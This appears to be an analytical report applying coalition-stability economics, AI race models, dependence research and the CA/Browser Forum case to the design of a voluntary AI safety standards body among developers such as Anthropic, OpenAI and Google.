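A and B will form a body without C, because each act of restraint brings them a joint benefit of 1.3 and takes only 1 from whoever performs it. With two acts, A gets 1.4 − 1 = 0.4 and B gets 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. Neither would leave, since the other would then stop and both would get nothing. C gets 0.50 from their restraint without restraining itself. If it joined, it would get 0.75 from three acts but lose 1 by its own, leaving it with −0.25.

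C therefore needs a side payment of at least 0.75, the difference between 0.50 and −0.25. C's act would be worth 0.7 to A and 0.6 to B, so together they would gain more than the payment, but neither would gain by paying it all alone. A would have to contribute at least 0.15 and B at least 0.05, and each has a reason to hold out for the other to pay more. If A paid 0.40 and B paid 0.35, A would end with 0.70, B with 0.45 and C with 0.50, leaving A and B better off than before and C no worse off.

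C could also bargain for more. Any payment between 0.75 and 1.3 would leave A and B no worse off in total, and they cannot directly observe how much C benefits. If C persuaded them that an act was worth only 0.1 to it, they would expect it to accept no less than 0.90. Side payments therefore give members a reason to exaggerate their reluctance, so members' own estimates of what restraint is worth to them need checking.

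Paying a new member to join can tempt existing members to leave, even if they can afford the payment. In the five-firm example, three members could pay a fourth 0.6 to join, since its act would be worth 1.2 to them. But each of the original three could then get 1.2 by leaving and letting the other three carry on.

Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation*, give a test that catches this problem. Add up what all the members get from the body. Then, for each member, work out what it would get if it alone left, and add up those amounts. Side payments can make the body internally stable only if the first total is at least as large as the second:

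Σ πᵢ(S) ≥ Σ πᵢ(S without i)

Here S is the set of members and πᵢ is what member i gets. The four equal firms get 2.4 in total by staying, but the amounts each would get by leaving alone add up to 4.8, so no division of the money will hold them together. For A, B and C the totals are 1.65 for staying and 0.50 for leaving. If A or B left, it would get nothing, because the remaining pair would stop. Only C could leave and still benefit. The inequality among the three firms makes the larger body possible, because each of A and B, the two that care most, knows that the body would collapse if it left.

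The division of the surplus still matters. A rule that gave each firm a share in proportion to its benefit would give C about 0.27, and C would leave for 0.50. In a numerical exercise in *Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements*, several well-known sharing rules also fell short, including the Shapley value, which gives each member a share based on its average contribution to the groups it might join. It is safer to give each member what it could get by leaving before negotiating over the remainder.

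### What economists have proved about unequal members

Scott Barrett examined side payments again in *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001). He found that they do little to enlarge a treaty among equal countries, for much the same reason as with the four equal firms. They can bring in more signatories when countries are strongly unequal, because those with the most to gain will cooperate anyway and can pay others that would otherwise do nothing.

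Simulations suggest that the difference can be large. McGinty (2007), in *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations*, simulated treaties among 20 unequal countries, with payments designed so that each signatory got at least what it would get by leaving. When benefits and costs were evenly balanced, stable treaties achieved 47% of the extra emission cuts that full cooperation would have brought and 72% of the possible gain in payoffs, compared with 5% and 9% for equal countries. These results come from particular simulated countries and don't prove a general rule.

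Finus and McGinty prove results for a model in which members choose how much restraint to exercise, not just whether to exercise any. Each extra unit of restraint costs more than the last, and the members divide the work to keep their joint cost down, so a member whose costs rise slowly does more. When the members are identical, the largest stable body again has three members.

Without side payments, a stable body has fewer than three members if the members that benefit most also have the highest costs. The low-cost members would contribute the most and gain little from it, so they leave. Much larger bodies can be stable if the members that benefit most have the lowest costs. Finus and McGinty construct a case in which all ten players stay without any payment and contribute about 2.4 times as much in total as they would separately. The case is extreme, because two players together receive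 84% of the benefits and the costs of the other eight rise more than 1,000 times as steeply.

Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge likewise found in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* that inequality made little difference without side payments. Inequality of this kind can help, but people designing a safety body should not count on finding it.

With well-designed side payments, a stable body in Finus and McGinty's model always has at least three members, and it can include everyone if benefits are unequal enough. For example, everyone can stay if one member receives 65% of the benefit and another 30%, whatever their costs. If members differ only in their costs, the stable body still has three members, even with side payments, although the cost differences can greatly increase the gains from cooperation. The journal version, Finus and McGinty's *The anti-paradox of cooperation*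 (2019), reaches the same conclusions.

AI developers probably fit the pattern in which cooperation is unstable without payments. Anthropic and OpenAI depend heavily on frontier models, so they may gain most from restraint, but a long delay would also hurt them most. Google and Meta have less at stake either way. If developers do fit this pattern, the model implies that Anthropic and OpenAI should pay Google and Meta to slow down.

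That would be hard to defend in public, and paying a competitor to delay a product risks breaching competition law. Instead of paying cash, Anthropic or OpenAI could cover a larger share of the body's running costs or give the other members free use of its safety tools. The conclusion could also change if Google or Meta has more to lose from an accident than one would expect from its advertising income.

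### How much depends on the assumptions

The stability test's reliability depends on its assumption about what the other members do after one leaves. In the five-firm example, the third member stays because the other two would stop if it left. If they carried on, it could leave and get 0.8 instead of 0.2. Real companies might well carry on for a while because they had promised customers they would or had already paid for the tests.

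The opposite assumption is that one departure makes the whole body disband. Then all five equal firms would stay, since leaving would reduce a firm's payoff from 1.0 to zero. Some economists assume a complete break-up, but it is hard to believe in this case. The four remaining firms could get 0.6 each by continuing, so disbanding would hurt them as well as the firm that left. A body that relies on the threat of disbanding has to explain why its members would carry it out.

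The two stability conditions also assume that a firm considers only the immediate result of its own move. A firm that left the five-member body would expect 1.6, but a four-member body would not be stable either. Another firm would leave, and the body would settle at three members. The first firm to leave would then get 1.2, which is still more than the 1.0 it had as a member, so foresight reduces the incentive to leave but does not remove it.

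Adding a sixth identical firm changes the answer. If all six held back, each would get 1.4. A firm that left would gain at first, but after further departures it would end up with 1.2, so a firm that cared about the final result would stay. This holds only if the others leave soon after the first. A firm that could collect 2.0 a month for a year before anyone followed it would probably leave.

**Playing more than once.** Developers release models repeatedly, so a member that breaks an agreement now may lose the others' cooperation later. Suppose the five firms face the same choice every quarter and all stop cooperating for good once they discover a breach. A firm that breaks the agreement gets 1.6 instead of 1.0 in the first quarter, and nothing afterward. A firm will therefore keep the agreement if it values a payoff next quarter at 37.5% or more of the same payoff now. Most companies value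 next quarter's payoffs much more highly than that, so repetition could keep all five in the agreement.

The required figure rises to about 61% if the others take two quarters to notice the breach, and to about 78% if they take a year. The figure also has to reflect the chance that the same situation won't continue into the next quarter. A developer that thinks it has an even chance of winning the race outright in the next three months has less reason to protect its reputation, however patient it is otherwise.

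The threat of punishment also deters a breach only if the other members would still carry it out afterward. The other four would gain by forgiving the offender and starting again, and an offender that expected this would have little to fear. One of Barrett's two models, a repeated game, accounts for this by considering only agreements that the parties would not want to renegotiate. In this model, treaties among many countries still achieved little. Repeated play therefore helps a safety body most when members find breaches quickly and can respond without giving up their own gains from cooperation.

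The examples assume that one firm's restraint adds to another's. For some risks, safety depends instead on the least careful firm. An attacker who wants help from a chatbot will go to the one with the weakest safeguards, so three careful developers would achieve little while two careless ones stayed outside the body. Caparrós and Finus (2016) studied agreements on weakest-link problems like this and found that identical members need no agreement, and that unequal members fail to cooperate without side payments. With the right payments, even a body that includes everyone can be stable. For such risks, it makes sense to pay the least careful developer first.

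A company may also regard the body's rules as harmful. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who accused the dominant laboratories of forming a cartel, might put a negative number where the examples have 0.4. Ansink and Weikard (2023), in *Agreeing on public goods or bads*, modelled a good that some parties want more of and others want less of. In equilibrium, all of them joined unless they were nearly identical, because an agreement spared them a wasteful contest in which each side undid the other's efforts. Lobbying for and against AI rules resembles such a contest. But the result applies to a body whose members bargain over how strict its rules should be, and an opponent has much less reason to join a body whose founders have already settled that.

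### Models of the AI race

In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared the laboratories' position to a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all would gain if everyone cooperated. The five firms start from the same position. Three of them escape it because the stability test lets a firm leave but assumes that every member carries out joint decisions, whereas a real member can also stay and cheat.

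Much of the formal work on AI races examines what happens without an agreement. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams that each choose once how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of disaster. In the model, the danger can increase when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to one another, or when they know more about one another's capabilities. The last finding is a concern for a body whose purpose is to share information.

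In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached a different conclusion about information by modeling how firms respond to each other over time. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady rate. As the leading model gets further ahead of what safety research can handle, the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits grows. If new capabilities stay hidden until a model's release, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

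The results differ largely because teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model choose only once. Such a team can use what it learns about a rival to decide how many corners to cut, but not to reward the rival's restraint later. AI developers make many such choices, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide for a lasting body. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's warning would matter more near the end of a race, when a developer might believe that the next model would decide the winner.

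Fudenberg and Koh also show how large a risk it might take to make profit-seeking firms slow down. If both firms race, their profits grow faster. Restraint gives up that extra growth in return for a lower risk of disaster. In symbols, their restrained strategy requires

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

where λ is the effective yearly rate of disaster from racing, g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when they race side by side. If that growth is 20% a year and safety research moves at half speed, λ must be at least 10% a year. This is a demanding condition, partly because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. They would slow down at lower levels of risk if they also cared about harm to everyone else.

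In a middle range of risks, racing and restraint are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing course alone. Each does best by matching what it expects the other to do, so a shared body could do a lot of good just by making each firm confident that the other will hold back. At low risk, only racing is an equilibrium, so the body would also have to change the payoffs.

A shared danger does not necessarily restrain anyone. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), whose subject is the race to artificial general intelligence, the leader and the follower both suffer the same damage if the leader's system proves unsafe. Their payoffs are

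Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the technology, S the follower's share of it, π the chance that the system is safe, D the damage if it is not, and I the cost of the investment. The damage doesn't affect whether a firm prefers to lead or follow, because it reduces both expected payoffs equally. If V is 10, S is 0.2, π is 0.5, D is 10 and I is 1, the leader expects −2 and the follower −4, so each firm would rather lead even though both expect a loss. Doubling the damage would lower both payoffs but leave the difference between them unchanged.

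*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the cancellation effect and argues that it would hold with more than two players. The calculation assumes that somebody will go ahead anyway. If a member's departure from a safety body would instead start a race that would not otherwise happen, the damage counts fully against leaving. A warning about catastrophe should therefore most influence members who believe the body depends on them.

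Some models leave out the shared danger. In the race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe development moves a company forward by 1.5 steps a round and safe development by 1. Unsafe choices raise a company's risk of losing all its own winnings, but they do not destroy anyone else's. The game can help explain how companies respond to pressure from rivals, but not why they would share a safety body.

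Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield used no formal model in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), but their list of conditions is useful for checking estimated payoffs. They argued that developers are more likely to cooperate when:

- they trust one another to do so;
- they gain a lot if everyone cooperates;
- they lose little if they cooperate and others do not;
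- they gain little by taking advantage of others' cooperation;
- they all lose heavily if nobody cooperates.

The five-firm example does badly on the third and fourth conditions. A firm that held back alone would lose 0.6, and one that abandoned four cooperating rivals would gain 0.6. A body could reduce the loss by letting members suspend their obligations when too few others comply. It could reduce the gain by withholding something useful from firms that leave, such as warnings about new attacks, as long as this did not endanger the public.

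The race models are of little help with unequal firms. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) does include a capability gap, but between two states. The leading state may pause from a position of strength, while the trailing state is tempted to cut corners to catch up. If companies behave similarly, a rule that slows everyone equally may be easiest for the leading developer to accept and hardest for the one behind. Most of the models also have only two players, so if one leaves, there is no shared body left for the other to keep going.

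As of early December 2026, no published model appears to show which AI developers would join a safety body and which would stay out. The *Pigouvian Matchmaker* proposal comes closest, since it allows any number of participants to make deals in pairs. Partners are easier to find and violations easier to see when there are few laboratories, but each pair still has to negotiate its own terms and set up its own verification. The eight companies in the dependence map would need 28 such deals to connect every pair.

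## Judging what unequal dependence will do to cooperation

Inequality among members can help or harm a safety body. In the stability models, unequal benefits allowed larger bodies to form because the members that cared most could pay the others to join. Those models leave out another kind of inequality, in which one member may be able to cut off another's chips, computing power or customers. A member with that power can use it to make a careless member follow the rules, but fear of being cut off can also stop a careful member from raising concerns.

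### Mutual dependence and power imbalance

When people say that two companies depend on each other, they may mean mutual dependence, which is how much the companies need each other in total, or power imbalance, which is how much more one needs the other.

Mutual dependence = D(A on B) + D(B on A)

Power imbalance = |D(A on B) − D(B on A)|

Suppose a dependence map scores each company's need for the other from 0 to 10. A pair that scores 5 and 5 has a mutual dependence of 10 and no imbalance. A pair that scores 9 and 1 has the same mutual dependence but an imbalance of 8. A pair that scores 1 and 1 also has no imbalance, but its mutual dependence is only 2, so either company could easily leave.

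Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption*, argued that earlier research had failed to separate power imbalance from mutual dependence. They tested the two separately on mergers between US companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000, since a merger is the most complete way for a company to stop depending on another. Mutual dependence made mergers more likely, and power imbalance made them less likely. A weaker company may be eager to merge with a stronger one, but the stronger one has little reason to give up its advantage. The same problem could arise in a safety body, where the members that most want limits on a powerful supplier have the least to offer it in return. Mergers are only indirect evidence about cooperation, though, because a merged company no longer has to cooperate with a rival.

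The choice of formula can change which pairs look most dependent. Adding the two scores makes a 9–1 pair equal to a 5–5 pair, while multiplying them makes it equal to a 3–3 pair. For imbalance, Wu et al. use the ratio of the two companies' power, which treats 2–1 and 10–5 as the same even though the second pair has much more at stake. Since the scores on any map of AI developers will be rough, it is safest to keep both original scores for each pair and check whether the conclusion holds under a different formula.

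### Carmakers and their suppliers

Gulati and Sytch (2007) measured both quantities at Ford and Chrysler. After 37 interviews, they surveyed the buyers responsible for individual car parts. Each buyer answered questions about a part's two largest suppliers, including how much of the part each supplied, how hard each would be to replace, and what share of each supplier's sales went to the carmaker. The usable data covered 151 relationships with 113 suppliers. The carmaker had the power advantage in 79 relationships and the supplier in 72.

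The buyers also rated each supplier on a seven-point scale against the best alternative, comparing price, quality, defects and similar points. A supplier that performs well tends to win more business, which raises mutual dependence, so Gulati and Sytch used a statistical method that estimates effects in both directions at once. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in mutual dependence improved the supplier's score by about half a point. The same rise in the carmaker's power advantage lowered the score by about 0.15, and the supplier's power advantage had no clear effect.

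Gulati and Sytch had expected power to help the carmaker. They attribute the harm they found to carmakers squeezing weak suppliers for a larger share of the gains, which damages the cooperation that produces those gains. One manager told them that "bullying the supplier does not pay in the long run." The finding of harm is less secure than the one about mutual dependence. When they accounted for the quality of the information the two companies exchanged, the estimated harm fell by almost half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

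Gulati and Sytch's findings on information matter most for a safety body. Companies that depended heavily on each other shared more accurate, detailed and timely information and did more work together, but they did not trust each other more. If this also holds for AI developers, a body can get useful reports from members that remain suspicious of one another. Gulati and Sytch found no clear effect of the carmaker's power on the quality of information. However, all the answers came from the carmakers' own buyers, who could have given a good rating to a supplier that had hidden a problem from them.

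Suppliers with a power advantage seldom used it. Many were small companies with little money or management time to spare for a fight, and they feared what a giant customer could do to them elsewhere. A map of dependence that covers one pair of companies and one product at a time won't show this kind of fear.

Other studies mostly agree that mutual dependence helps. *Exchange Interdependence and Interfirm Interaction*, by Gundlach and Cadotte, found that companies in a simulated market used coercion less often and had less lasting conflict when their joint dependence was higher. The evidence on imbalance is more mixed. Piskorski and Casciaro argue that imbalance does more damage when mutual dependence is high, citing profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992. For example, two equal companies might split a gain of 100 into 50 each. If resentment at an unequal split reduced the total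 to 60, a stronger company that took three-quarters of it would get only 45. But *The effects of balanced and asymmetric dependence on supplier satisfaction* (2018) reports that suppliers can be more satisfied in a lopsided relationship. So imbalance does not always cause resentment, although a satisfied supplier might still hesitate to report a fault to its main customer.

### Experiments with unequal players

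In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) paired up 436 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each round, both players received tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied each player's contribution by that player's productivity and split the total equally between the two. Players saw each other's contributions after every round. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, and after the 20th round and each later one, there was a 50% chance of another.

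A player who contributes a token gets back only part of it, so each does better in any single round by keeping everything. Full cooperation can last only if each player has more to lose from the partner's future refusal than it can save by refusing now. For player i with partner j, the condition is

δ × rⱼeⱼ / 2 ≥ (1 − rᵢ / 2)eᵢ

where e is a player's tokens per round, r its productivity and δ the chance of another round. The left side is what i would lose next round if j stopped contributing, and the right side is what i saves by refusing now. Putting the numbers from the five versions of the experiment into this condition gives the following results.

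| Version | Tokens (A, B) | Productivity (A, B) | A's cost; gain from B | B's cost; gain from A | Chance of another round needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 10; 40 | 10; 40 | 25% |
| Unequal tokens | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 15; 20 | 5; 60 | 75% |
| Unequal productivity | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 2.5; 32.5 | 17.5; 47.5 | 37% |
| Aligned inequality | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 3.75; 16.25 | 8.75; 71.25 | 23% |
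| Misaligned inequality | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | 1.25; 48.75 | 26.25; 23.75 | Impossible |

One measure of a player's dependence is how much it gains from the other player. Aligned inequality has the largest power imbalance of the five versions, since B gets 71.25 tokens a round from A and A gets only 16.25 from B. Yet full cooperation is easiest to sustain in this version, because A gives up very little by contributing. Under misaligned inequality, the imbalance is less than half as large, but B would have to give up 26.25 tokens a round to keep a partner who can offer only 23.75, so B has no reason to do so, however long the game lasts.

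The players behaved much as the condition predicts. Aligned pairs earned the largest surplus, and cooperation between misaligned pairs quickly broke down. Part of the gap in earnings came from the design, because full contributions would have earned an aligned pair a surplus of 75% and a misaligned pair only 45%. But aligned players also contributed a much larger share of their tokens. Most of the richer players in aligned pairs matched the share that their poorer partners gave. In misaligned pairs, the richer player often matched only the number of tokens, which was a much smaller share of what they had.

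Even when the more productive player has more resources, the inequality can be too large to sustain cooperation. With the same productivities, if A had more than about 93% of the tokens, B could no longer withhold enough to influence A. *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas* (Hubner, Staab and colleagues, 2024) compares the division of resources that produces the most with the one that best keeps cooperation going when future rounds are less certain. Both give more to the more productive player, but the second is less unequal. People designing a safety body that has to survive shocks should therefore be wary of an arrangement that works best only when conditions are stable.

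Some safety work is useful only once there is enough of it. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) studied this kind of problem in *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*. Players started with unequal amounts of money and had to reach a fixed target through successive contributions. If a group missed the target, its members had a 50% chance of losing everything they had left. Inequality made groups less likely to succeed, while communication made success much more likely. In successful groups, the richer players tended to signal early that they would pay more, and the inequality largely disappeared by the end.

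Equal demands can fail in such a game. Suppose one player has 60, another has 20, and together they must contribute 30. If neither contributes, they keep 30 and 10 on average. If each contributes 15, the poorer player ends with 5, less than the 10 it would keep on average if neither contributed. If they contribute in proportion to what they have, 22.5 and 7.5, they end with 37.5 and 12.5, and both gain.

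### What carries over to companies

Hauser and colleagues studied online workers rather than companies. The workers earned $1 for taking part and an average bonus of $1.70, whereas a board that delays a model may put billions of dollars at risk and has to answer to shareholders. The players were also anonymous, and each pair stayed together for the whole game. AI developers deal with one another under their own names, often under several contracts at once, so a dispute about safety can spread to an unrelated supply deal.

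The biggest difference is that the players knew each other's tokens and productivity and saw every contribution. A developer can only guess how much a month's delay would hurt a rival, and may never learn that the rival skipped a test. Cooperation that is easy to sustain when everyone sees a breach immediately may therefore fail among companies, even if their resources are similarly aligned.

The comparison between what a company gives up and what its partners can withhold should still apply, because it does not depend on anyone's sense of fairness. The richer players' behaviour is a weaker guide to what companies will do. Some of those players voluntarily matched their partners' share, but a large company's managers may feel less obliged to match a smaller rival's sacrifice, or may match it only when customers and regulators are watching.

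### The CA/Browser Forum

The CA/Browser Forum, founded in 2005, shows what happens when a few members control the others' access to the market. In this voluntary body, companies that issue website certificates and companies that make browsers write common security rules. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real website. The browser accepts the certificate only if the browser maker includes the issuer on its list of trusted issuers, and otherwise warns the visitor.

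A certificate that fails in a major browser is almost useless to a public website, so every commercial issuer needs Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. The browser makers need issuers as a group, because secure browsing would stop working without certificates, but they can manage without almost any single issuer. Mutual dependence between the two groups is therefore high, but so is the power imbalance between a browser maker and an individual issuer.

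The voting rules seem to protect the issuers, because a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the issuers that vote, as well as more than half of the browser makers and other software companies that vote. In 2019, Google proposed cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398. Shorter lives are safer, because a stolen or outdated certificate stops working sooner, but website owners have to renew more often. All seven software companies that voted supported the proposal, but it failed because only 11 issuers voted for it, while 20 voted against and two abstained. These counts are worth checking against the ballot results on the CA/Browser Forum's website.

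In February 2020, Apple announced that its software would reject certificates valid for more than 398 days if they were issued on or after 1 September. Issuers could use their votes in the CA/Browser Forum to block a change to its common rules, but they could not stop Apple from setting its own. They could still sell longer certificates, but few website owners would buy one that iPhones would reject. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit, and in July the Forum's members voted it into the common rules.

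In April 2025, issuers and browser makers voted on Apple's proposal to cut the maximum certificate lifetime to 200 days in March 2026, 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. This time 25 issuers voted in favour, five abstained and none voted against. All four browser makers voted in favour. The issuers had known since 2020 that a browser maker could act alone, and Google had said in 2023 that it intended to bring in a 90-day limit with or without a vote.

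Fear was probably only part of the reason for the change. Software that renews certificates automatically had become common by then, so shorter certificate lifetimes were less of a burden, and some issuers could sell the software. Discussion also seems to have affected the timetable, since Apple's first draft would have cut lifetimes to 45 days in 2027. The issuers had some influence over how quickly lifetimes would shorten, even though the vote on whether to shorten them was close to a formality.

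The browser makers can also remove an issuer without a vote. In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established issuer, citing repeated compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Mozilla and Apple later took similar steps. Certificates issued before the cut-off kept working until they expired, so most of Entrust's customers avoided a sudden failure. Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, another issuer, in 2025. Entrust had voted against shorter certificate lifetimes in 2019, but Google's stated reasons concerned Entrust's later conduct.

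The CA/Browser Forum has done well on the tests of stability. Its rules have become stricter, and most issuers have stayed, partly because leaving would not free them from the browser makers' requirements. But the rules are enforced mainly through the browser makers' control of their own lists of trusted issuers. Google could stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, but no issuer could impose a similar penalty on Google if it became careless. A body built this way can hold its weaker members to strict rules for as long as its stronger members want it to.

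### When a supplier of computing shares a body with its customers

A company that sells computing power to other members of a safety body has some of a browser maker's leverage. Suppose the members agree to a month of outside testing before each release, and one laboratory skips it. The laboratory's supplier could refuse to provide more capacity until it finished the tests, which would probably hurt the laboratory more than a reprimand or a small fine.

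Whether the supplier would do this depends on how much it would lose. Google lost very little by dropping Entrust, but it would damage its own investment if it cut off Anthropic. A threat against a small laboratory is easier to believe. A threat to hold back new capacity is also more believable than a threat to switch off machines already in use, because the supplier would lose less and do less harm to the laboratory's customers. Google took a similar approach with Entrust when it let existing certificates expire.

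The comparison with browsers is weakest when a supplier has to restrain itself. Shorter certificate lifetimes make almost no extra work for Apple, because the issuers and their customers do most of it. But a month of testing would delay Google's own Gemini models as well as Anthropic's Claude. To influence Google, Anthropic would have to withhold something Google values more than that month, and while computing power is scarce, Google can sell the capacity Anthropic uses to someone else. This resembles misaligned inequality in the experiment, where the player with the most to give up had a partner with too little to offer. A supplier in this position may enforce rules on its customers that it neglects to follow itself.

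Other members could also doubt the supplier's motives. A supplier that develops its own models may win customers when it punishes a laboratory, even if the laboratory deserves it. Google was in a similar position when it dropped Entrust, because Google also issues certificates, but they are a very small part of its business. With AI models, the other members would find it much harder to tell enforcement from an attack on a competitor.

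Fear of retaliation could silence a customer even if the supplier never threatened anyone. Suppose a laboratory learns that its supplier has released a model without the required tests. Reporting this would lower the risk of an accident, a benefit worth $20 million to the laboratory. If the laboratory sees a 1% chance that the supplier would respond with a late delivery costing it $5 billion, the expected loss is $50 million and it will keep quiet. If it could avoid that loss by switching suppliers for $500 million, the expected loss would be only $5 million and it would report the breach. The case of the carmakers' suppliers suggests that this fear can outweigh a real advantage in a particular relationship.

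A laboratory may also be reluctant to report its own failures, because a report of a dangerous flaw could give its supplier both useful information about a competing model and grounds to hold back capacity. Certificate issuers have similar reasons for silence, but public logs record most of the certificates they issue, so outsiders can often find a faulty one without the issuer's help. An issuer that hides a mistake risks a worse punishment if someone else discovers it. There is no comparable public record of failures inside AI laboratories. Gulati and Sytch's data do not show that power worsens the information companies exchange, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Still, it would be sensible to keep reports away from anyone at the supplier who decides on prices, deliveries or competing models.

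These pressures would affect the three sponsors of the planned Standards Authority unequally. Anthropic buys much of its computing from Google. OpenAI's largest reported contracts are with Microsoft and the cloud company Oracle, neither of which has a reported role in the authority. Anthropic and OpenAI depend little on each other, so neither could do much to force the other to comply by withholding business. If the authority relied on Google's leverage to enforce its standards, the standards would constrain Anthropic much more than OpenAI, and would constrain Google least.

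## Choosing members and sharing costs and votes

Who belongs to a safety body affects how much leverage its members have over one another. Admitting Microsoft to the planned Standards Authority, for example, would add a member that could put pressure on OpenAI as its supplier but is also a competitor with its own products to protect.

### A small strict body or a broad loose one

The economist Mancur Olson made the classic case for small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A company that pays for something its whole industry benefits from keeps only its own share of the benefit. If the total benefit is V, the company's share of it is F and the cost is C, the company will pay the whole bill by itself only if

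F × V > C

Suppose a testing programme costs $30 million a year and is worth $100 million to the industry. If ten companies share the benefit equally, each gains $10 million and none will pay for the programme alone. If one company gets 40% of the benefit, it gains $40 million and will pay even if nobody else does. In a small group, each member's share tends to be larger, and members can more easily see who isn't contributing.

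A dominant member can therefore get a body started, but the others may then leave that member to pay for everything. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. In 1966, he and Richard Zeckhauser found signs of it in NATO, where the larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence. The pattern weakened in later years.

Olson also distinguished groups that want more members from groups that want fewer. Companies trying to reduce a shared danger gain from each extra participant, while companies competing for customers would rather have fewer rivals. AI developers are doing both. If large customers start to insist on models that a safety body has approved, its members could profit by keeping other developers out.

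The political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski treat voluntary programmes as clubs in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006). Members accept costs that the law does not impose, and in return they share a good name that outsiders cannot use. Few companies join if the rules cost more than the name is worth, and the name loses its value for all members if they ignore the rules.

Prakash and Potoski's main evidence comes from ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a company's effects on the environment. It requires companies to follow certain procedures, which outside auditors check, but doesn't set a particular level of pollution. They studied about 3,000 American plants and estimated that certification improved compliance with air-pollution law and reduced toxic emissions. Careful companies are more likely to seek certification, so the estimates depend on how well the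 researchers corrected for this. Still, the results suggest that a broad club with modest rules can do some good if somebody checks its members. Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme that at first had no such checks, attracted poor performers.

A shared name also exposes each member to the others' mistakes. If three developers each have an independent 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance that at least one has an accident is about 6%. Admitting a fourth developer with a 10% chance raises this to about 15%. If the body's rules reduced the newcomer's chance to 4%, the group's chance would be just under 10%.

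Keeping the fourth developer out, which these figures seem to favour, protects the other three only if governments and customers distinguish members from non-members. After an incident at one frontier company, the Australian government proposed rules for all of them. If other governments do the same, the three will suffer for the fourth's accidents whether or not it is a member, so they would do better to admit it if membership made it more careful. The best remaining argument for a small body is that three companies can agree on a demanding rule much sooner than fifteen can.

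The Dumfries House Principles are close to the other extreme. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that they call for developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms but are not intended to shape future regulation. Almost any company could support them without changing how it releases a model.

### Who belongs in the planned Standards Authority

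The authority's three sponsors, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were discussing a standards body before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported. Their leaders all wanted a single US-led system of rules, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

The group of sponsors is small partly because other companies opposed a more ambitious plan. In July, the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy noted for the Council on Foreign Relations. According to 李, a draft order for a public-private regulator then stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. Leaving Meta out made agreement easier, but Meta's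 opposition had already helped deprive the authority of legal backing.

Meta and many open-weight developers are expected to be absent from the first assessments, which 李 attributes to the unsettled definition of a frontier model. Open-weight developers publish their models' parameters so that anyone can run them. The authority would write the benchmarks used to decide which models need assessing, and a developer whose models later reached the threshold could come under its standards. Meta might then have to follow standards that three of its competitors had written.

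Cohere's Aidan Gomez has accused the leading laboratories of forming a cartel, a charge that applies most directly to this kind of arrangement. Even rules written in good faith can favour the companies that wrote them. A test costing $20 million would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $40 billion in sales, but 10% of the revenue of one with $200 million. Exempting small companies, as Hassabis proposed, would spare them the cost but give them no say in a threshold they might cross later. Konwinski (2026) argues more broadly in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a handful of private companies could end up deciding who may work at the frontier and which kinds of research they may do.

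Cohere has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells models that customers can run on their own machines, and its enquiries surged after the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). It has also agreed to merge with the German company Aleph Alpha in a deal that values the combined company at about $20 billion. But the authority's sponsors have commercial interests too, so Cohere's interest is no reason to dismiss the complaint.

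Gomez's alternative is harder to defend. He wants the public and governments to find solutions in consultation with industry and to coordinate them globally (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He also praised President Trump for opposing self-regulation. Two weeks later, Trump published an accord that relies mainly on companies' internal controls. As long as the US government is unwilling to write binding rules, rejecting the authority could leave American developers without common testing rules.

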